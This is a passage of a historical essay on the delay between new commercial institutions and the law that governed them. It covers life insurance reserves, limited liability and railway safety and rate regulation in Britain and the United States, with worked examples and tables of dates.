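The legal lag in English marine insurance was very long if measured to the first statute, but merchants fitted rules to the practice with hardly any delay. They had detailed rules by the 1570s and revised them faster than Parliament could have. The system worked because underwriters and shipowners dealt with each other constantly, often swapped roles, and learned within a year or so who paid.

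It worked much less well for anybody else. *London Marine Insurance 1438-1824*, Leonard's later history of the market, stresses that the merchant-insurers could not control outsiders. They had no power over an insurer who walked away from arbitration, and New Lloyd's could only hope that its rivals would stop taking bets on lives. Custom also did not protect the sailors on a ship that was worth more sunk than afloat. For these people the delay was real, and judging by the preambles, it was their complaints, and the Treasury's, that moved Parliament.

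### Why a life insurer needs reserves

People who buy life insurance are an extreme case of outsiders because they may pay premiums for decades before anyone, often a widow or orphan, learns whether the insurer can keep its promise.

The difficulty comes from charging the same premium every year while the risk of death rises. Suppose a hundred elderly people each buy a three-year policy that pays $1,000 at death. Five die in the first year, ten in the second and thirteen in the third. Ignoring interest and expenses, a level premium of $100 a year exactly covers the claims over the three years.

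| Year | Members paying | Premiums | Claims | Fund at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 95 | $9,500 | $10,000 | $4,500 |
| 3 | 85 | $8,500 | $13,000 | $0 |

After the first year the company has $5,000 in hand, but it needs all of it, because it still owes $23,000 in claims and can expect only $18,000 in premiums. The $5,000 is the reserve, though it looks like profit. If the directors pay it out as dividends, five families will get nothing, but not until the second and third years. New customers can hide the shortfall for longer, because their early premiums will pay the old customers' claims.

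A company can also hide it by counting too much of each future premium. Suppose it charges $120, of which $20 is meant for agents and rent. A sound valuation counts only the $100 left for claims. If the company counts the full $120, expected premiums rise to $21,600 and the reserve it appears to need falls to $1,400.

### Britain: publicity

The Society for Equitable Assurances, founded in London in 1762, was the first office to sell life insurance at level premiums calculated from the buyer's age. The Crown had refused it a charter, so it used a deed of settlement, like the unincorporated companies described in the previous section. Many life offices followed in the next century, and some were badly run. Neither merchant custom nor the act of 1774 dealt with whether they had enough money to pay claims.

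The Albert Life Assurance Company, which had grown by absorbing other offices, collapsed in August 1869. Later that year a judge refused a petition to close a second large insurer, the European, because it could pay the debts already due, which was the legal test of solvency. A life insurer could pass that test for years while holding far too little money to cover its future claims. The European failed within about two years.

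Parliament passed the Life Assurance Companies Act in August 1870. A new company had to deposit £20,000, and life premiums had to go into a separate fund. Companies had to send the Board of Trade, a government department, yearly accounts in a set form and periodic valuations by an actuary, a specialist in the mathematics of insurance. The act also let a court count future claims when deciding whether an insurer was insolvent, which reversed the *European* ruling. But it did not prescribe a reserve. Companies could choose their own assumptions about deaths and interest as long as they published them. The British called this system "freedom with publicity", and it lasted well into the twentieth century.

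### The United States: commissioners

American states chose supervision earlier. New Hampshire appointed the first insurance commissioners in 1851, and Massachusetts and New York had their own by the end of the decade. The strictest commissioner was Elizur Wright, a mathematician and antislavery campaigner. In London in 1844, he had watched old men auction their life policies to speculators because they could no longer afford the premiums and their insurers would give them little or nothing back.

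Wright lobbied for a Massachusetts law of 1858 that required life insurers to hold proper reserves, and then became the commissioner who enforced it. He valued each company's policies himself, using a standard mortality table, 4 percent interest and only the part of the premium meant for claims. Companies from other states had to meet the same test to sell in Massachusetts. A second law, in 1861, dealt with the auctions by requiring a company to use most of a policy's reserve to keep the cover going for a time after the customer stopped paying. Insurers resented Wright and he lost the post in the mid-1860s, but other states adopted his method of valuation.

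Some large insurers would have preferred one federal regulator to dozens of state ones, and they arranged a test case. Virginia required out-of-state insurers to deposit bonds with its treasurer. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York fire insurers, sold policies without the deposit, and a court fined him $50. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction because it considered an insurance policy a local contract and so not part of the interstate commerce that Congress may regulate. Insurance regulation stayed with the states for the next 75 years.

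Reserve rules did not stop dozens of life insurers from failing in the 1870s, particularly where supervision was lax. The next scandal concerned what companies did with their surplus. In 1905 a fight for control of the Equitable Life in New York (no relation of the London society) drew so much publicity that the state legislature opened an inquiry under Senator William Armstrong, with Charles Evans Hughes as counsel. The three biggest companies were solvent, but they had sold policies under which they kept the customers' share of the surplus for up to twenty years and then divided it among those still alive and still paying. Until then, managers controlled huge sums that no reserve rule covered and had almost no duty to account for them. Hughes traced the money to lavish salaries and commissions, lobbyists and political campaigns. In 1906 New York banned these policies, limited the companies'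 expenses and new business, and prohibited political contributions. Other states copied much of this legislation.

The federal government prosecuted an association of nearly 200 fire insurers for fixing prices in six southern states, and the insurers relied on *Paul* in their defense. On June 5, 1944, in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, the Supreme Court reversed itself by four votes to three and held that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce. This put every state insurance law in doubt. Congress settled the matter on March 9, 1945, with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left regulation with the states and applied federal antitrust law, after a delay, only where the states did not regulate. By then the insurers who had once sought federal supervision were defending the state system.

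### The dates

The two problems, and the two countries, need separate clocks.

| Clock | Marine insurance, England | Life insurance, Britain | Life insurance, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1426 | 1762 | 1812 |
| Wide use | 1570s | about 1850 | about 1850 |
| Visible disaster | 1693, convoy | 1869, Albert | 1870s, company failures |
| First response | 1601, court of assurances | 1870 | 1851, New Hampshire |
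| General statute | 1746, insurable interest | 1870 | 1858, Massachusetts reserves |
| Working enforcement | 1756, Mansfield's court | early 1870s | about 1860, Massachusetts |
| Settled rule | 1746 | 1870 | 1906 |
| **Years to general statute** | | | |
| from first use | 320 | 108 | 46 |
| from wide use | about 170 | about 20 | about 8 |
| from disaster | 53 | 1 | law came first |

The marine column is the most open to argument. Its disaster was that insurers failed to pay, and the act of 1746 did nothing about that, so the 53-year gap between them means little. The first response could instead be London's Assurance Chamber of 1577, or a King's Bench ruling on a policy in 1588, which i-law records as the first reported in that court. In the life columns, 1762 marks the first level premiums by age, 1812 marks the first American company chartered to sell life insurance to the public, and "about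 1850" is a judgment about when enough households depended on these policies. Britain's registration act of 1844 also covered insurers, but it did not deal with reserves. The American dates are those of the leading state, and some states were decades behind Massachusetts.

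## General incorporation and limited liability, 1811 to the 1930s

Rulers and legislatures at first granted incorporation as a favor, to one company at a time. During the nineteenth century it became available to any group of founders who filed the right papers and paid a fee. New York made this change for manufacturers in 1811, and Britain made it for most businesses in 1844. Neither act gave shareholders the limited liability they now expect, which means they can lose only the money they put in. Historians disagree by about 75 years over when this protection became normal.

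### From grant to registration

A general incorporation statute lets anyone who meets fixed conditions form a corporation without a special charter or act. Harris counts New York's act of 1811 as the first in the world. It covered only certain kinds of manufacturing. According to Zhang and Morley, a company could have at most $100,000 of capital and nine directors, who all had to be shareholders, and it could last only twenty years.

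The act also made shareholders responsible for any debts left when the company dissolved, "to the extent of their respective shares of stock". New York's judges were unsure whether this meant that shareholders lost only what they had already paid for their shares or that they had to pay the same amount again. In two cases that ran between 1816 and 1826, *Slee v. Bloom* and *Briggs v. Penniman*, the courts decided that they had to pay again, a rule known as double liability.

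Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois passed similar acts and repealed them within several years. A more lasting wave began with Pennsylvania's 1836 act for iron manufacturers. Connecticut opened incorporation to every industry in 1837. By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had a general act of some kind.

Britain moved in smaller steps. The *Chartered Companies Act, 1837*, in the Irish Statute Book, let the Crown set in a grant how much members would owe on each share for the company's debts, but every company still needed its own grant. The Joint Stock Companies Act of September 5, 1844, removed that requirement. It created a registrar, and a company became a corporation once it had completed two stages of registration at £5 each. According to the preamble, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Joint Stock Companies Act*, registered companies would have the qualities of corporations "with some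 Modifications". The most important was that shareholders remained liable for all the company's debts.

A companion act of 1844 created Britain's first court procedure for closing, or winding up, a failed company. With the Court of Chancery's permission, creditors could now dissolve a registered company that could not pay them and collect the shortfall from its shareholders. Creditors of the York Buildings Company had waited more than a century for Parliament to dissolve it. Banks stayed under the old system, since the Irish Statute Book's *Joint Stock Banks Act 1844* required any joint-stock bank founded after May 6 of that year to obtain letters patent, a form of royal grant.

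Limited liability followed on August 14, 1855. The act was meant to let members limit a liability "to which they are now subject", according to the preamble in O'Reilly's *The Limited Liability Act*. A company needed at least 25 members to use the act, which excluded insurers and did not apply to Scotland. Parliament replaced it eleven months later with an act that covered the whole United Kingdom and required only seven founders. The founders signed a memorandum that gave the company's name, purpose and capital, and stated whether its shareholders' liability was limited (Irish Statute Book, *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*). Each founder had to take one share, but Chaplin (2016), in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, points out that the share had no minimum value and that the founders did not need to have paid anything for it.

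The act of 1856 relied on warnings to protect people who dealt with these companies. A limited company's name had to end with the word "Limited", and the company had to display the name outside every office or pay a fine of up to £5 a day. An officer who signed a bill that omitted the company's name could have to pay it personally. Anyone could inspect the register of shareholders for a shilling. Directors who knowingly paid a dividend while the company was insolvent became liable for its debts, up to the amount of the dividend. A creditor owed more than £50 could serve a written demand and, if the company did not pay within three weeks, ask a court to wind it up.

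The same act barred partnerships of more than twenty people from most kinds of business unless they registered or held a grant. Large new firms could therefore no longer use the unincorporated company, which lawyers had developed in response to the Bubble Act.

Banks could register with limited liability from 1858. Insurers gained the same right under the Companies Act of August 7, 1862, which combined the earlier acts and became the model for company law across the British Empire. The act also let founders form a company "limited by guarantee", whose members promise a fixed sum toward its debts if it fails.

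### One failure under five rules

Suppose ten people each buy 100 shares in a cotton mill at £10 a share, raising £10,000. The company fails with debts of £20,000, and its property sells for £4,000, which leaves the creditors £16,000 short. The liability rule determines how much of that they can recover from the shareholders.

- Under **unlimited liability**, creditors can collect the whole shortfall from whichever shareholders have the money.
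- Under **pro rata liability**, which California used until 1931, each shareholder owes a share of the shortfall in proportion to the shares held. Here that is a tenth.
- Under **double liability**, each shareholder must pay the face value of the shares a second time, if the debts require it.
- With **partly paid shares**, each share has a face value of £15, but the company has collected only £10 of it. Shareholders still owe the other £5.
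- Under **full limited liability**, shareholders have paid for their shares in full and owe nothing more.

The table ignores legal costs. Its last two columns suppose that five of the ten shareholders have no money left.

| Rule | Each shareholder pays | Creditors recover | Each solvent shareholder pays, if five are penniless | Creditors recover, if five are penniless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | £1,600 | £20,000 | £3,200 | £20,000 |
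| Pro rata | £1,600 | £20,000 | £1,600 | £12,000 |
| Double | £1,000 | £14,000 | £1,000 | £9,000 |
| Partly paid | £500 | £9,000 | £500 | £6,500 |
| Full limited | nothing | £4,000 | nothing | £4,000 |

The company has lost the same amount in every row, and the liability rule only divides that loss between shareholders and creditors. Unlimited liability is best for creditors, but it makes solvent shareholders pay for penniless ones, so every shareholder has a reason to worry about the others' finances.

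Partly paid shares protect creditors less than the table suggests, because the directors can call in the remaining £5 a share while the mill is still running and spend it on a last attempt to save the business. If that fails, the creditors end up with the £4,000 in the bottom row. Parliament dealt with this in 1879 by creating reserve liability, a sum that a company could demand from its shareholders only once it was insolvent and in liquidation.

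### The campaign and its opponents

Victorian opponents of limited liability thought it immoral as well as risky. Earl Grey complained in the House of Lords that the 1855 bill abandoned the old maxim that every partner is liable for all of a firm's debts. The banker Lord Overstone warned that the commercial world would "teem with all monstrous things". In an 1854 pamphlet, William Hawes called the change an injustice to every man who ran his own business, and such a man would indeed have to compete with people risking far less. The philosopher Herbert Spencer, writing about railway boards in 1855, observed that a group will do things each member would refuse to do if he felt personally responsible.

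Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the bill of 1856, based his case on freedom of contract. He saw no reason for the state to interfere if investors wanted to cap their losses and suppliers who could see the word "Limited" were willing to deal with them. He also argued that obstacles to forming companies would stop ninety-nine good schemes to prevent one bad one. He preferred to let them all start and give the courts enough power to deal with those that went wrong. John Bright, a Manchester member of Parliament, thought both sides were exaggerating.

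It is less clear who wanted the change, since Chaplin notes that historians have found little enthusiasm among the investors and businessmen who stood to benefit. She traces the shift in opinion to the late 1840s, when a railway boom, the financial crisis of 1847 and the French revolution of 1848 persuaded John Stuart Mill and others that more people needed a way to share in companies. The American example helped, as did the large number of lawyers who entered Parliament in 1852. From early 1853 Lowe, the solicitor Edwin Field and the shipowner Robert Lamont ran a covert campaign for new legislation. *When Limited Liability was (Still) an Issue* (Djelic, 2013) describes an unlikely coalition between those who wanted to enfranchise men and those who wanted to enfranchise capital, in which the second group's arguments prevailed.

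The opponents' worst fears did not come true, partly because the new form spread slowly. Chaplin cites the historian J. B. Jefferys, who calculated that limited companies made up only 10 percent of important English firms by 1885. In *Private Contracting, Law and Finance*, Acheson, Campbell and Turner examined about 500 sets of company articles from before 1900 and found that firms also voluntarily offered shareholders many of the safeguards that later became law. Foreman-Peck and Hannah (2015) point out in *UK Corporate Law and Corporate Governance before 1914* that the Companies Acts applied only to registered companies.

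This evidence is about how companies treated their shareholders. The opponents were at least as worried about creditors, and there they may have been partly right. Harris gives the example of American investment banks, which the New York Stock Exchange required to be partnerships until 1970, so that partners could be personally liable for the debts. The banks then converted to limited liability, ending with Goldman Sachs in 1999. By 2007 Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers each owed more than thirty times their shareholders' capital. Harris does not claim that limited liability alone caused the crash of 2008, but people tend to borrow more when someone else will bear part of the loss.

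### Was 1855 the turning point?

In the usual account, 1855 is the turning point in the history of the company. Djelic calls Britain's Limited Liability Act of that year a key event because it turned limited liability from a rare and dubious privilege into an ordinary feature of companies, and because other countries copied it. In 1911 Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, called the limited liability corporation "the greatest single discovery of modern times" and ranked it above steam and electricity.

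Economists later gave reasons for this view. Henry Manne argued in 1967 that large companies with thousands of passive shareholders could not exist under unlimited liability, because buying a single share would put an investor's whole fortune at risk. In 1980 Paul Halpern, Michael Trebilcock and Stuart Turnbull added that shares with unlimited liability could not have a single market price. In the example of the mill, a share is much riskier for a rich person to own than for a poor one, so the two would not pay the same for it.

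Harris divides the history of limited liability into three periods rather than identifying a single turning point. In the first, from about 1600 to 1800, shareholders' liability was not yet a separate legal issue, for example in the East India companies. A Google Books search for "limited liability" found no uses before 1773 and only a handful by 1820.

In the second period, from about 1800 to 1930, lawmakers became able to settle liability separately from incorporation, partly because drafting had changed. The Crown had used a standard form for its charters, but promoters negotiated acts of Parliament clause by clause and could ask for a clause on liability. Lawmakers could also use such a clause to impose liability, which led to corporations with unlimited liability. Britain's act of 1844 created many of them.

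Full limited liability became the rule almost everywhere only in the third period, from the 1930s. Harris defines it strictly, to mean that creditors cannot reach any of the shareholders' private assets, so a company with partly paid shares does not qualify.

The evidence for this long middle period comes from several places.

Massachusetts granted more charters than any other American state in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it denied manufacturers limited liability until 1830. Several charters made shareholders personally liable for any judgment a creditor could not collect from the company. After a wave of business failures in 1829, the state limited shareholders' liability to the unpaid balance on their shares. New York adopted its milder rule in 1811, but its textile industry grew no faster than that of Massachusetts.

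California kept pro rata liability until 1931 and still grew faster than most other states. Share prices did not change significantly when the rule ended, though they should have risen if investors had considered it a serious burden.

**Partly paid shares**, which the canal companies had relied on, were common in Britain long after 1855. By the third quarter of the nineteenth century, companies had usually collected 50 to 70 percent of their shares' face value, and companies in an 1897 sample had collected 70 percent on average.

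British banks operated under several liability rules at once. Acts of 1825 and 1826 allowed banks to have many shareholders, but only with unlimited liability, and investors still traded the shares regularly. The City of Glasgow Bank, which had unlimited liability, failed in 1878 and ruined most of its shareholders. Parliament passed an act in 1879 to help other banks give up unlimited liability, and it introduced reserve liability so that depositors would keep some protection. By 1889 no unlimited banks were left, and England had 40 banks with full limited liability and 62 with reserve liability. Reserve liability survived in British banking until the mid-1950s. The United States imposed double liability on the shareholders of national banks in 1863, lifted it for new banks between 1933 and 1935, and repealed the last of it in 1959.

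Harris argues persuasively that full limited liability became universal late, but the act of 1855 still mattered because it first let most companies limit their shareholders' losses without a special grant. A Victorian who still owed £5 on a share could work out the most he could lose, which an investor in an unlimited company could not do. The American evidence is also less clear than Harris suggests. Zhang and Morley cite studies which found that by 1832 limited liability was the default for corporations in most states, though legislatures commonly imposed double liability on banks.

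The economic effect of limited liability is harder to establish. Massachusetts and California grew quickly without it, but we do not know how fast they would have grown with it, and Harris calls for careful statistical studies. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, argues that the modern corporation evolved because it is an effective response to complexity and uncertainty. Harris asks why, if evolution was selecting the best rule, it took more than a century and began by producing more variety. That is a good objection to the claim that full limited liability was inevitable, but it does not show that the rule was a bad choice. The best rule may have changed as companies borrowed more and their shareholders became more scattered.

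### Did registration have to wait for a stronger state?

Zhang and Morley offer a different reason why general incorporation came so late. A company's shareholders are mostly strangers with claims on a single pool of money, so if a court lets one well-connected shareholder take money out early, the others are left with less. Members of a guild or a small merchant community can shun a cheat, but strangers cannot discipline one another this way. They will invest only if they expect courts to apply the same rules to every shareholder, wherever they live, which only a strong state can ensure. On this view, weak states could support a few companies by backing each one directly, but they could not offer incorporation to everyone.

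American history fits this argument. The number of counties tripled between the 1790s and the 1830s, and new courts came with them. The 1861 edition of a leading treatise on corporations cited five times as many cases as the 1832 edition, and states passed most of the general incorporation acts between those editions.

China provides the best test because it enacted a modern company law in 1904, before it had a strong state. For decades almost no businesses used the law. Long-distance trade had flourished in China for centuries, so demand was not obviously lacking. The state was too weak to seize much of what companies earned, so fear of confiscation does not explain the delay. Incorporation increased noticeably only after the government began to build up its administration in 1929. But China also went through a revolution and years of civil war after 1904, which would have discouraged investors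 under any company law.

England fits the state-capacity explanation less well. By Zhang and Morley's account, it had a functionally modern state by the late seventeenth century, yet Parliament did not allow incorporation by registration until 1844. A lack of state capacity may explain why England had no such law in 1600, but not why it had none in 1800. Zhang and Morley accept that other factors affected the timing. In the United States, for example, existing chartered corporations often opposed acts that would bring in new competitors, and farming states were slower to pass such acts than manufacturing ones.

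### The dates

In Britain, registration and limited liability should be timed separately. The timeline for registration began with the East India Company in 1600 and reached working enforcement with the winding-up act of 1844. The rule counts as settled in 1862, 262 years after first use, because registration under that year's act remained the normal way to form a company for more than a generation. The timeline for limited liability starts around 1800, when Harris thinks the question first arose. Most British firms could not have limited liability before the act of 1855, so it could not become widespread until after that. The disaster in this timeline, the collapse of the City of Glasgow Bank, was a failure of unlimited liability.

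New York's 1811 act covered both general incorporation and limited liability, so the United States has one column. Connecticut's 1837 act would be a better date if the statute had to be open to every industry. American enforcement could also be dated from 1867, when Congress first let corporations use federal bankruptcy law, instead of the 1820s. The settled dates for limited liability exclude banks. The British settled date is the least certain in the table, since nobody has worked out exactly when partly paid shares went out of use.

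| Clock | Limited liability, Britain | Registration and limited liability, United States |
|---|---|---|
| First use | about 1800 | 1780s |
| Wide use | after 1885 | about 1830 |
| Visible disaster | 1878, City of Glasgow Bank | 1829, Massachusetts failures |
| First response | 1825, charters with liability | 1811, New York |
| General statute | 1855 | 1811, New York |
| Working enforcement | 1856, winding-up with capped liability | 1820s, New York courts |
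| Settled rule | about 1930 | 1931 |
| **Years to general statute** | | |
| from first use | about 55 | about 25 |
| from wide use | law came first | law came first |
| from disaster | law came first | law came first |
| **Years from first use to settled rule** | about 130 | about 145 |

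## Railways, 1830 to 1906

When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, lawmakers still thought of a railway as an improved road. *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* (Byles, 1910) explains that they passed the early private acts, which incorporated the companies and let them raise capital, expecting a company to provide only the track. Members of the public would run their own vehicles on it, as they did on the highways.

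Separating ownership of the track from operation of the trains proved unworkable. A coach driver can steer around an obstacle, but a train driver can only brake, and a heavy train takes a long distance to stop. One company therefore had to own the track, run the trains, set the timetable and employ nearly everyone whose mistake might cause a collision. Passengers had to trust strangers with their lives, and a farmer with only one line nearby had to pay whatever the company charged.

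### Inspectors without orders to give

In 1839 Parliament required gates and gatekeepers wherever a railway crossed a public road at ground level. An act of 1840 let the Board of Trade appoint railway inspectors and demand reports of accidents. The return for 1841, reproduced on The Peel Web, listed 24 deaths in accidents that passengers could not have prevented and 28 deaths among railway workers. The count of workers was incomplete because the Board did not ask companies about accidents that posed no danger to the public.

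An act of 1842 gave the Board its one strong power. A company had to give notice a month before it opened a passenger line, and again ten days before. If the inspector thought the line unsafe, the Board could postpone the opening a month at a time until the company fixed the problems.

On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, killing nine third-class passengers riding in low open wagons. William Gladstone, as President of the Board of Trade, steered a further act through Parliament in 1844. Companies that obtained new powers from then on had to run at least one train each way every weekday, with seats and a roof, for a fare of no more than a penny a mile. The act also allowed the state to buy new lines after 21 years or to revise the charges of very profitable ones, but no government used either power.

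Sonning also showed how little the common law offered a dead passenger's family. An injured passenger could sue a careless company, but the claim ended if the passenger died, and relatives had no claim of their own. A coroner's jury could only declare the object that had caused the death forfeit, an old penalty called a deodand. The Sonning jury valued the engine and wagons at £1,000. The Fatal Accidents Act of August 1846 let a victim's spouse, parents and children recover their losses from whoever was at fault, and Parliament abolished the deodand in the same month. The new act covered deaths of every kind, including those in mills and mines.

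Inspectors had almost no control over a line once it had opened. In 1868 Parliament required trains that ran twenty miles without stopping to have a means for passengers to alert the crew. In 1871 it extended inspection to every new station, junction or siding on an existing passenger line, and let the Board hold inquiries into accidents and publish the results. The Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making britains railways safer* treats the 1871 act as the founding law of the modern inspectorate. But the act also denied inspectors "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company" (Irish Statute Book, *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*), in line with the official doctrine of the time that a company should be solely responsible for the safety of its trains.

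As a result, a quiet new branch line needed the latest equipment before it could open, while an old main line with far more traffic could run without it. After a fatal accident on the old line, an inspector could publish a recommendation, but the company could ignore it.

### Three known remedies

By the 1870s the inspectors were recommending the same three things again and again.

The first was the block system. Railways had originally kept trains apart by time. After one train had passed, a signalman stopped the next for perhaps five minutes, then let it go on with a warning. This did not help if the first train had broken down around a bend. The block system keeps trains apart by distance. The company divides the line into sections, each with a signal box, and only one train may be in a section at a time. Before sending a train forward, a signalman asks the next box by telegraph for permission.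 The signalman there gives it only if the previous train has passed with the lamp on its last vehicle, which shows that no carriages have broken loose.

Interlocking dealt with junctions, where movable rails called points send a train onto one track or another. A hurried signalman might signal a train to proceed and forget to move the points. Interlocking connects the levers for points and signals in one frame, so that the lever for a signal will not move until the points for that route are in position.

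On early trains, only the engine and a few vans had brakes, and guards worked the van brakes by hand. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every vehicle in the train through a pipe. The simple type works only while the pipe is intact, but in the automatic type the pipe holds the brakes off, so they go on by themselves if it breaks or the train comes apart.

Engineers proposed the block system around 1850 and installed the first interlocking frame at Bricklayers Arms Junction, in London, in 1856. The leading companies had adopted both widely on their main lines by about 1870. Trials of continuous brakes followed. Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* describes tests on the North Eastern Railway in 1877 in which trains running at 50 miles an hour stopped in 15 seconds and 650 feet on average.

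The remedies had serious opponents. According to Byles, early critics of the block system said it would slow traffic, make drivers less careful and bring dangers of its own. Some companies adopted it only in part, letting a second train into an occupied section after a wait, and people blamed the block system for the collisions that followed. When an express derailed in 1873 on points at Wigan worked from a distant signal box, critics blamed interlocking. Engineers responded with a lock that held the points still while a train passed over them. The objection about delay proved wrong, since companies found that shorter sections let them run more trains on the same track.

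The Board of Trade could not order companies to adopt safety measures, so it tried to embarrass them into doing so. From 1873 companies had to report how much of their network had block working and interlocking. On August 30, 1877, the Board sent them a circular about brakes, and from 1878 they had to report on those too. This worked on most of the large companies, but not on those that cared least about their reputation or had the least money to spend.

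### Armagh

On June 12, 1889, an excursion train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for the seaside town of Warrenpoint. It had 15 vehicles full of Sunday school children and others. The driver had expected 13 and at first refused to take more without help. The official inquiry, transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, reconstructed what happened next.

The engine stalled about 200 yards from the top of a long slope. The official in charge, a chief clerk named Elliott, decided to take the front five vehicles ahead and come back for the other ten. Separating the train disconnected its brake pipe, and because the brake was not automatic, only one hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the rear vehicles. As the engine tried to start, it rolled back slightly and bumped them, and they ran away down the slope. After a mile and a half, moving at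 perhaps 40 miles an hour, they hit the next train coming up from Armagh. The staff had locked many of the carriage doors on both sides. By July 8, 78 passengers had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and about 260 had reported injuries.

Major-General Hutchinson, the inspector, held Elliott most responsible. The company's rules already required a guard to walk back 1,200 yards and stop any following train, but nobody had done so. In a test with the same engine and an experienced driver, a similar train climbed the slope easily. Better management would therefore have prevented the disaster under the existing law. But Hutchinson also concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented it, whatever mistakes the staff made. The line had opened in 1864, before the Board began to require the block system on new lines, so the company had never had to install it.

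The company was among those slow to adopt safety measures. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the President of the Board of Trade confirmed on July 15 that the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's standard. He had already promised a bill if the inquiry found that automatic brakes would have prevented the collision.

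The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on August 30, 79 days after the accident and twelve years to the day after the Board's brake circular. Its first section let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on its passenger lines by a set date. The brakes had to work instantly, apply themselves if the connection failed and act on every vehicle. Before giving an order, the Board had to consider how much traffic a line carried and hear objections. The Board then issued orders, and Byles reports that every passenger line in the United Kingdom had to comply, though the Board could grant exceptions.

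The Armagh disaster strongly supported the case for automatic brakes. It gave weaker support to the block system, which would only have made the collision less severe, and none to interlocking. Parliament could act on all three within weeks because inspectors had spent years settling what a good railway should have. The disaster added hardly any technical knowledge, but it made it politically indefensible to let the companies refuse these measures.

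Rail travel became safer. According to the statistician J. Holt Schooling's figures, reprinted in *Railway Statistics* (2024), a passenger's chance of dying in an accident fell from 1 in 17.9 million journeys in 1877–81 to 1 in 75.6 million in 1897–1901. The act explains only part of the improvement. Most large companies had started installing the equipment earlier, and the first period includes the Tay Bridge collapse of 1879, which killed about 75 people and which no signal or brake would have prevented. Passenger deaths in collisions fell from 12 in 1875 to 2 in 1912, according to Hansard (1913), although single years are a poor guide to rare events.

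Railway workers gained much less from the act. Of the 919 people who died on the railways in 1887, 422 were workers and contractors and only 25 were passengers in train accidents, according to a newspaper report reprinted in *Shocking Rail Safety Report* (2024). In 1890, 18 passengers died in train accidents, but total railway deaths had risen to 1,076, the Wellingborough & Kettering News reported in *The Railway Death-Rate*. Parliament let the Board regulate excessive working hours in 1893, but waited until 1900 to let it make rules about the equipment and methods that endangered workers.

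### American courts and a commission without teeth

In the United States, judges adapted the law to railroads before legislatures did, and mostly in the railroads' favor, as with the fellow-servant rule for injured workers. Trains killed livestock that wandered onto the line. Most earlier common law would have required the railroad to build fences, but courts in Northern states gave that job to the neighboring landowners, according to an essay in Big Think. Courts also made passengers bear the loss for goods packed too badly to survive the jolting, although carriers had traditionally been liable for almost any damage. The legal scholar Howard Schweber calls the resulting principle "the duty to get out of the way". The essay presents this flexibility as a strength of judge-made law. It spared the country a long wait for statutes, but it moved costs from the railroads to people who had little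 say in how the railroads ran.

In 1853 a train plunged through an open drawbridge at Norwalk, Connecticut, killing 46 people. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) lists this accident first among several disasters. In 1869 Massachusetts created the country's first expert railroad commission (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Charles Francis Adams Jr., whose book describes the brake trials, was a member. Like the British inspectors, the commissioners could investigate and publish their findings but could rarely compel railroads to act. In August 1871 an express ran into a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The railroad had to pay damages for negligence, but an investigation found that it had broken no law.

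### Rates

A railroad must pay for track and stations however many trains it runs, so its costs are mostly fixed. It therefore gains from any extra freight that brings in more than the cost of hauling it. Where railroads competed with each other or with river boats, prices fell close to that cost. In a village with only one line, the railroad could charge far more, so a short trip often cost more than a long one over the same track.

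Farmers objected, many of them through an association called the Grange. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the "Granger laws", which capped charges or set up commissions to do so. In the leading test case, the Chicago grain warehouse firm Munn and Scott argued that Illinois had taken its property without due process of law by limiting what it could charge for storage. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate prices in a business "affected with a public interest", and it upheld railroad rate laws in companion cases the same day.

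States could control only part of each railroad, however. The railroad in *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway v. Illinois* charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry grain to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter trip. The Supreme Court ruled on October 25, 1886, that a state could not regulate the price of an interstate trip, even for the part inside its own borders. Most long-distance freight crossed a state line, so the ruling left its rates unregulated.

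Congress had been debating a federal law for years, and the ruling forced it to pass one. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 4, 1887, required rates to be "reasonable and just" and made railroads publish them. It banned secret discounts, agreements to share traffic, and charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line under similar conditions. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose five members served fixed terms and could require railroads to produce their books and keep uniform accounts.

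The commission could not enforce its own orders and had to ask a court to do it. In 1897 the Supreme Court took away much of its remaining power. In a case against the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway, the Court held that Congress had not clearly given the commission power to set future rates. The commission could condemn a rate as unreasonable, but the railroad could replace it with one slightly lower and restart the dispute. In the *Alabama Midland* case later that year, the Court held that competition at the more distant town could make conditions there different enough to justify a higher charge for the shorter trip. This excused most of the pricing that the farmers had complained about. Caputo quotes the historian Thomas McCraw's verdict that by the late 1890s the commission had become "a mere collector of data".

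Congress repaired the first defect with the Hepburn Act of June 29, 1906, which let the commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained and the commission held a hearing. The order took effect without a court's approval, and a railroad that ignored it faced a fine of $5,000 a day. In 1910 the Supreme Court said that courts should review only whether the commission had stayed within its powers and avoided arbitrary decisions, not whether its orders were wise. Caputo treats this as a bargain that let expert agencies govern complicated industries but left judges, legislators and voters less able to tell whether those agencies were governing well.

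### Couplers

American railroads joined freight cars with a link and pin. As two cars came together, a worker stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Many lost fingers or hands, and hundreds died every year. Automatic couplers that locked on impact already existed, but each company's cars traveled over other companies' lines, so a new coupler was useful only if those companies adopted a compatible one.

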